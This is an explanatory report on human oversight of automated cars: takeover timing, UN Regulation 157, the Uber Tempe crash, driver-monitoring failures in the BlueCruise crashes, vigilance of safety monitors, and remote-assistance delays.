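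How the Act applies to machinery is less settled. Under the 2024 text, it applied directly, so some industrial robots with AI safety functions would have had to comply with both Article 14 and machinery law. During the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, legislators considered leaving machinery to its own law, so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated text. Either way, the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to alert a supervisor to dangerous situations, and it allows the supervisor to act remotely only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position.

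## Handing control back to a driver

When a Level 3 car approaches one of its operating limits, such as the end of a motorway, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person may be reading or watching a film, and has only seconds to resume driving.

### The steps of a takeover

The car must first detect that it will soon be unable to continue driving itself. It then issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they are holding and moves their hands and feet to the controls. They must also work out how fast the car is going, where the other vehicles are and why the car issued the request. They can then choose what to do, start to steer or brake, and bring the car under steady control. These steps overlap, so a driver may grip the wheel before understanding the scene.

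Researchers disagree about which step ends the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that some researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others measure until the first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers return their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, so touching the wheel is weak evidence that they are ready to drive.

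A driver can take over deliberately and still control the car badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the safety of a takeover depends on the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation, as well as on takeover time. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 s after the automation switched off before their steering settled. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time, although slightly unsteady steering seldom causes a crash.

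### Pooled evidence on takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60 s countdown, so it mostly reflects drivers using the extra time they were given.

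Many of the studies compared two conditions, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
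| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 s |

The estimates for closed eyes, traffic and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

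A handheld device has a large effect because drivers must move their arms from the task to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

These averages are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the averages usually left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, since crashes depend on the slowest drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average to make a first input, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If such times follow a lognormal distribution, about 1 driver in 80 would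 need more than 10 s. The drivers in that experiment were under little time pressure, so some could probably have been quicker.

Takeovers on real roads can look faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. But these cases involved test drivers who were supervising prototypes and were already supposed to be watching the road.

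### How much warning a driver needs

A longer warning delays the driver's first input, but by much less than the added warning time. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), earlier pooled analyses found that each extra second of warning lengthens the takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 s. Extending a warning from 5 to 10 s would therefore give the driver roughly 4 s more between the first input and reaching the hazard.

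In an experiment at 120 km/h by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given 5 s of warning before a hazard made their first input after 2.1 s on average, which left them 2.9 s before they reached it. Drivers given 7 s responded more slowly, after 2.9 s, but had 4.1 s left. Li and colleagues (2021) compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s after the takeover and found that drivers needed at least 4 s to keep collisions below a preset rate. A short takeover time can thus be a sign that a driver is in trouble, and several studies have found that hurried drivers brake or steer too sharply.

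Researchers have recommended warnings of 5 to 15 s. Liang and colleagues calculate from these recommendations an average margin of 6.0 s on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 s, and suggest that the best margin may be two to three times the takeover time. This calculation is weaker than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, an experiment that compares 4 s with 7 s can show that 7 s is better, but not that it is enough.

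A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, yet in one study older people preferred 45 s of warning to 15 s. A car approaching its exit could address both concerns by announcing the exit a minute ahead and making the formal request later. Liang and colleagues favour adjusting the warning to the driver and the traffic, which would require the car to predict how long that driver will take. Cameras can show where the driver is looking, but are much less reliable for judging what the driver has understood.

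### Failures that come without a warning

A car can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake without detecting it, so the driver gets no request.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) exposed 24 drivers to silent failures in a simulator. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, the system steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt they had sufficient control.

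George and colleagues found that drivers' slower reactions went with a slightly stronger sense of control, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. Complacency is another possible reason, but it fits badly with their results for drivers who steered together with the automation through the same wheel. Drivers reacted faster in that setup, and also tended to feel more in control, than when either they or the automation had full authority.

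The faster reactions under shared steering also call for some caution, because the study measured reaction time differently in the two arrangements. Under shared steering, it measured the time until the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the automation's, whereas under alternating control it measured the time until the driver had applied enough force to take authority. This could explain part of the difference in reaction times.

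The study tested supervised Level 2 driving. The participants were aged 23 to 36, had no pedals to operate and knew that the system might fail. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, but it gives an inspector reason not to accept drivers' confidence as proof that they can intervene in time. A Level 3 driver who is reading would probably do worse, because nothing would prompt them to look up before the collision. Better takeover requests can't solve this, so the car needs independent checks that detect its mistakes.

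### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a request that the driver take over. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the event.

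The car keeps driving during the demand and may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle forces it to. Within 4 seconds, it must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, add a vibration or other physical signal. It also switches off any film or game on its built-in screens, but it can't stop the driver from reading a book or using a handheld phone.

If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 s after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², to give following drivers a chance to respond. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Once stopped, the car will not move off without the driver, who has to restart it before using the system again.

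Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver can also override the system by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough. Neither passing the attention check nor overriding the system proves that the driver has understood the situation, and a person can look straight at a hazard without recognising it.

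The car must also check that somebody is available to take over. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car makes a transition demand. Otherwise, it needs at least two kinds of evidence from the last 30 s that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. Without them, it warns the driver and must make the demand within another 15 s. The car could therefore keep driving for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 s after the driver falls asleep before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 km in that time, which is acceptable only if it can drive the whole distance safely by itself.

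Some dangers leave no time for a handover. If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving where appropriate. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and it may suppress a driver's input that would itself cause a collision. For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation sets a threshold for the time to collision, above which the car must avoid hitting it:

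T = v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, T is about 1.04 s, provided the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis would still be getting ready to steer.

The car must record each transition demand, the reason for it and how the driver switched the system off. But the timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, which is too coarse to measure a takeover that lasts two or three seconds. An inspector who wants to know how well owners take over should ask the manufacturer for more detailed records of steering, braking and gaze.

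### Cars sold with this function

The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021 with a maximum speed of 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

Manufacturers have moved more slowly than regulators. Honda began leasing 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, at first for traffic of up to 60 km/h and later for up to 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in 2024. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being. George and colleagues note that most driving automation on sale is still Level 2.

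Availability varies by country and model. In Great Britain, buyers can check the official list on the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026. Because so few of these cars are in use, there is little independent evidence of how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests after months of uneventful trips.

### A 10-second warning at 130 km/h

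At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 m every second, or 361 m during a 10 s warning. If the driver does not respond and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m to stop. To give the full warning and still stop before a point where it can no longer drive itself, the car must identify that point at least 524 m ahead.

The regulation requires much less of the car's sensors. In a car approved for 130 km/h, they must reliably recognise objects 150 m away, which leaves about half a second before the car must start braking at 5 m/s² to stop in time.

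| Speed | Distance in a 10 s warning | Distance including a stop at 4 m/s² | Minimum sensing range required | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 201 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 374 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 524 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

A car that first detects a blocked lane 150 m ahead has to start braking almost immediately, long before most drivers could take over. Even with the 450 m range that Aurora claims for its lidar, the driver would have only about 8 s before the car had to start braking at 4 m/s².

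The missing distance has to come from a map, which can place an exit or a tunnel kilometres in advance, or from traffic services, which can report roadworks and fog. The designer should allow for errors in the map and in the car's position, and for a gentler stop, since braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² raises the total distance from 524 m to 687 m. If the map is out of date and workers have closed a lane overnight, the car must rely on its sensors alone and handle the closure itself.

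Slowing down during the request also gives the driver more time. A car that slows from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 14 s to cover the 361 m, about 4 s longer than at a steady 130 km/h.

### When the car has to stop by itself

Some danger remains after the car stops, which is why the usual term is "minimal risk condition". A driver who approaches the stopped car at 130 km/h, takes 2.5 s to respond and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 183 m to stop. From that far away, the driver may not realise that the car is stationary.

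The regulation therefore requires a system approved for speeds above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The car may still stop in its lane if the road has no hard shoulder or traffic blocks the way to it. A designer can make such stops less frequent by keeping the system off roads with few places to stop, or by starting the manoeuvre early enough to reach the next stopping place.

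A failure that forces a car to stop may also make stopping harder. A car that has lost its main power supply or part of its braking system needs a backup to steer and slow down. The regulation allows for a car with a severe failure no longer meeting all the requirements, so an inspector should ask to see the stopping manoeuvre with each critical component disabled, including at night and on a bend. The inspector should also ask whether the car calls for help after stopping, since an unresponsive driver may be ill.

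A takeover is a usable safeguard when the car can predict a limit well in advance and keep driving safely during the warning period. A motorway exit meets both conditions. Worsening rain can too, if the car slows down as its sensing range shrinks. A takeover often lets the journey continue without an unnecessary stop.

The car has to brake, steer or reach a minimal risk condition without waiting for anyone when a tyre bursts, an obstacle suddenly appears or the driver has fallen asleep. A manufacturer that can't demonstrate that its car does this should not let the driver look away from the road.

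## Keeping a human monitor attentive

The better an automated system is, the longer its human monitor watches with nothing to correct.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

A driver whose attention wanders soon notices the car drifting, but an automated car stays in its lane even when the person monitoring it stops paying attention. After many hours of this, looking away seems safe, and it nearly always is. Researchers call the resulting poor monitoring automation complacency. It adds to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

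Human monitors become more complacent as failures become rarer, so better software doesn't always make a monitored car safer. If the software makes e dangerous errors per million miles and the monitor misses a fraction m of them, e × m errors go uncaught. If e falls from 10 to 5 but m rises from 20% to 40%, the monitor still misses 2 errors per million miles.

People also miss rare things they are actively looking for. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

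### Experiments on long watches

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and pressed a key whenever it moved two steps at once.

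In Mackworth's research on people keeping watch, detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to a review by the US National Academies. Later studies of many other tasks found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch temporarily restored performance.

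A monitor may respond less often because they perceive signals less well or because they have become more reluctant to act on a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of real signals the person reports, F is the proportion of harmless events they report by mistake, and z converts each proportion into a score on the normal distribution. If H falls from 84% to 74% while F falls from 5% to 2.3%, d′ stays at about 2.6. The person still distinguishes signals from harmless events as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before reporting one. Making signals more frequent may reduce that reluctance, but rest is unlikely to.

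Monitoring an automated car produces a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had 22 people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that the participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that the response to hazards fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes in a follow-up study. Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

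Both studies used simulators, where a missed hazard hurts nobody, and presented hazards far more often than a real road does. People might be more alert on a real road because of the danger, though the rarity of hazards would lower their alertness. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular fleet, but the decline is well established.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

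On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to monitor it. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
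|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the class to unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicts that it will stay still or continue along the next lane | Looking down |
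| 2.6 | Changes the class to bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the class to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the class to bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 s | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
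| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Steering |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement, even though it had tracked her across most of the road. It also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

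### What the car could have done

Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the car recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, according to the stopping-distance formula. But Uber's software was designed not to brake hard to soften a collision that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent. It also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

Uber's converted Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the automated system was driving, because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation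 assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard car would avoid the dummy or slow considerably before hitting it.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That result also came from a simulation, which Uber ran itself. Still, the revised software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, which addressed a fault the crash had exposed.

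### What the operator could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure counts only the time after the car came out of a bend 243 feet away, because drivers in a bend seldom look beyond their own lane.

The estimate appears slightly too strict. It seems to subtract the 2.1 s the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. By the stopping-distance formula, with the 0.92 g braking rate the police measured, the driver had about 2.7 s from the end of the bend to react. A typical surprised driver needs 1.5 s, and even one who took the 2.5 s that road engineers allow would have had just enough time.

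However, those response times come from people who were driving. Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, cites several studies to argue that a supervisor's reaction time grows the longer the car has been driving itself. This car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It is also unclear from how far away a monitor could have seen someone in the dark. A police officer repeating the approach saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but she was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for somebody. An attentive monitor would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but the margin was smaller than the officer's test suggests.

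The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 s on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it differs from the vigilance decrement in the experiments, where people were trying to watch. A ban on phones addresses the distraction but not the vigilance decrement. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

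### Uber's role

The company had made the operator the main protection in an emergency, but its car did not alert her during the one second when it held back braking. The alert came 0.2 s before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

Until autumn 2017, Uber had also put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made recording easier, so that it could run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague beside her who would have seen the phone. Cruise, a competitor, still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

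A camera recorded the operator's face on every trip, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, supervisors found 18 operators through these checks who had broken the phone rule. The true number was probably higher, because there were so few checks. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award.

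The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. That ranking is a fair account of what happened that night, but replacing the operator would have left the next one with the same job and almost no supervision.

### Crashes with supervised driving systems

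Car owners who supervise Level 2 systems now do a similar job without an employer, training or a shift limit. Several earlier NTSB investigations of crashes involving these systems found that drivers had relied too much on the automation. One of these drivers, in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved a Ford using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Each Ford hit a stationary vehicle at night at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

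BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking and warns the driver after 5 s of continuously looking away. In the San Antonio crash, the driver spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the central screen, probably for navigation. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 s. Even a 0.2 s glance restarted the 5 s count, so the system rated him attentive until the impact.

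In the Philadelphia crash, the driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the road for the last 5 s, although an image showed her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

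Each driver was also the only dependable protection against this hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that it has never detected moving, to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond reliably in such conditions either. The owner's manual warned of limitations but didn't mention the 65 mph threshold, so a driver who had read it could still expect the car to slow down.

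The NTSB asked for better detection of distraction and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported.

Crash counts are a poor way to compare these systems because manufacturers don't all learn of crashes in the same way. Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 incidents with the US regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

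### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies generally use monitors while they test a new vehicle or test in a new city, and remove them when they consider the system ready. Waymo's monitors are trained specialists who sit in the driver's seat. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat, where they could tell the car to stop but couldn't reach the pedals. In January 2026, Tesla said it had begun offering some rides there without a monitor in the car.

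Both completed cases in the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* had a person on board to oversee the vehicle. One was the Tempe crash. In the other, a reversing lorry hit a stopped shuttle at low speed in Las Vegas in 2017. The attendant might have moved the shuttle out of the way, but its hand-held controller was in a storage compartment. Even a fully alert attendant might not have been able to help in time.

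As of April 2026, the list's two open cases involve Waymo cars in Austin and Santa Monica. Taking the monitor out of a car removes the problem of keeping that person attentive, but the system must then handle every error the monitor would have caught.

### Cameras and warnings

Sensors that check for hands on the wheel provide weak evidence of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, and some people have attached weights to the wheel to fool the sensor. Cameras are better because they measure gaze directly, but the two Ford crashes show that their usefulness depends heavily on the rules for interpreting gaze.

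The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP sets stricter rules for cars seeking its top ratings. It expects a warning after 3 s of looking away, or after a total of 10 s within any 30 s. Only a 2 s look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 s. A cumulative rule might have triggered a warning, although the records don't show whether he looked at the road for 2 s at some point before the final 5 s.

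BlueCruise's warnings escalate from a message to a chime, a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car slows to 6 mph or stops. This sequence works best for a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill. It does little to hold the attention of someone who looks up briefly at each warning. The San Antonio driver had received two warnings in the 30 s before his crash. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that 14 people driving Teslas let fewer warnings escalate over time, but also learned to fit other activities around the reminders.

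Some evidence suggests that getting people to look up is worthwhile. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (2016), Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues gave drivers visual tasks of different lengths before showing them a road scene. How long the drivers looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard in front of them. But they only had to press a button, and the experiment directed their attention to the road. A warning can redirect attention in the same way only if it comes early enough. At 75 mph, a car travels about 170 m in the 5 s before BlueCruise's first warning.

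### Shorter watches and a second person

The laboratory evidence supports watches of about half an hour. Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their initial performance. Before the crash, Uber required a break after 4.5 hours of driving. Afterwards, it required one after 2 hours and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. These limits may reduce fatigue, but most of the vigilance decrement would occur well before even the 2-hour break.

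Two people could swap seats every 30 minutes, at the cost of a second salary. Uber brought back a second person when it resumed testing in December 2018. Two people in the same car are unlikely to lapse independently, because both are bored by the same empty road and each may rely on the other to watch. If each missed 30% of the system's errors, both would therefore probably miss more than the 9% expected from independent lapses. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by trusting automation. A second person probably does more to discourage obvious misconduct, such as watching television, than to prevent ordinary lapses.

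After the crash, Uber also installed a camera that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. This review matters because the operator, unlike an owner alone in a car, knows somebody will see a pattern of short glances away from the road. The NTSB said only that these measures began to address the problem, and Uber's testing, on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, was too limited to show more than that.

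### Active tasks and planted events

Giving the monitor something to do helps only if the task involves watching the road. Uber's tablet drew attention away from it. In experiments with a simulated aircraft, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people were poor at noticing failures of a consistently reliable automated system when they had other tasks, but did well when monitoring was their only job. Those sessions were much shorter than a working day, so they don't show that a monitor with no other duties will stay alert.

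Temporarily returning control to the person looks like a promising way to keep them attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people take over an automated task for 10 minutes, and afterwards they were better at detecting its failures. An operator of test cars could likewise schedule periods of manual driving, which would also keep the monitor in practice. The handover adds some risk, so it should happen on a quiet road or with the car parked.

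To keep baggage screeners alert, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into some of the X-rays and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback that ordinary monitoring lacks, and measures their performance. A company testing self-driving cars can stage errors with a dummy on a closed track, since it can't put a pedestrian in front of a car on a public road. On the road, it could display a harmless symbol that the monitor must acknowledge. But a monitor who spots the symbols might still fail to notice when the car misjudges a cyclist, and a symbol on a dashboard screen would draw the monitor's eyes away from the road.

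### How to recognise a nominal monitor

A monitor is nominal if they hold the title but would be unlikely to change the outcome. A job description doesn't show whether a monitor is nominal. Uber's operators, for example, had written duties, three weeks of training and instructions to keep their hands hovering over the wheel.

For each hazard the company expects the monitor to handle, an assessor can start by comparing the time available to respond with response times measured late in a watch. The monitor also needs controls within reach and accurate knowledge of what the system can't do. Ford's drivers lacked that knowledge if they expected the car to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at 70 mph.

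The assessor should next watch recordings of ordinary shifts chosen at random. A company that reviews recordings only after complaints can't use a low number of violations as evidence that its monitors are attentive. The assessor should also ask whether monitors can stop a test without losing pay or favour.

If a monitor rarely intervenes, the software may be good or the monitor may be missing its errors. Engineers can tell which by searching the recordings for errors that needed correcting and counting how many the monitor corrected. They can add cases by staging errors in unannounced trials on a track, at least half an hour into a watch. If monitors catch all 60 staged errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

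If a company can't say how often its monitors miss errors, the assessor should judge the car as though nobody were watching it.

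## Supporting driverless vehicles from a remote centre

A driverless car has nobody on board who can help when its software can't resolve a situation, so it sends a request to a person at a remote centre. That person usually knows nothing about the car until the request arrives and has to make sense of an unfamiliar street from camera views.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a van with its hazard lights on, and the software can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move. The car sends a short question and its camera views over the mobile network, and the request waits in a queue until a remote assistant is free. The assistant reads the question, looks at the street from several angles and picks an answer to send back. The car compares the answer with its current sensor data. If it accepts the advice, it plans its own path round the van, waits for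 a gap in the oncoming traffic and does all the steering and braking.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. The company's assistants respond to requests from the cars and don't continuously watch any vehicle. A car can reject their advice. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad.

A round trip over the network takes 0.3 to 0.5 s. If the assistant needs 20 s to understand the scene and answer, the network accounts for about 2% of the total. The wait in the queue can be far longer than the network delay or the assistant's response time.

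The street can also change before a remote assistant's answer reaches the car, so assistants should identify things for the car and let its software determine when to move.

### Why delay matters more in remote driving

A person who steers and brakes a car remotely bases every correction on delayed images, and each correction takes effect after a further delay.

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), Provost, Hawlader and colleagues measured the steering and video delays on a prototype at the University of Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the remote steering wheel and the one in the car, and put a light in front of the car's camera and a detector on the remote driver's screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the car's wheel moved a median of 311 ms after the remote wheel, and the light took 190 ms to appear on the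 screen. The whole loop took about half a second, and about 20 ms longer on 4G.

The mobile network contributed only about 25 ms of that half second. Provost and colleagues subtracted the delays they could measure and estimated that the car's steering mechanism took about 270 ms and its camera about 120 ms. A faster network would have helped this car very little. However, the car was stationary in a car park and the remote driver was in a nearby building. A moving car that switches between phone masts could have longer and less regular delays.

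The next table adds half a second to the 1.5 s that a surprised driver typically needs to react, and assumes braking at 7 m/s². It also assumes that the brakes respond no more slowly than the steering, which the Luxembourg team did not test.

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Stopping distance, driver in the car | Stopping distance, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 2 m | 8 m | 10 m |
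| 30 km/h | 4 m | 17 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 35 m | 42 m |

Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right but sees no response for half a second. If the driver turns the wheel further during that time, the car swings too far, and the next correction may also be too large. Slowing down helps because the car drifts less before each correction takes effect.

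Nobody has established a single delay above which remote driving becomes unsafe. Provost and colleagues cite a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games, which found that performance got worse beyond 100 ms and became unacceptable beyond 500 ms, and a recommended maximum of 170 ms from a 2007 review of remotely operated robots. Both limits are weak grounds for approving a car on a public road. A company would do better to test its own drivers at the speed it intends to allow, with realistic delays and interruptions.

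If the connection is lost, a car that receives remote assistance can still drive without advice, but a remotely driven car no longer has a driver, so it must be able to stop safely by itself.

### What seven companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

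They were more forthcoming about delays.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

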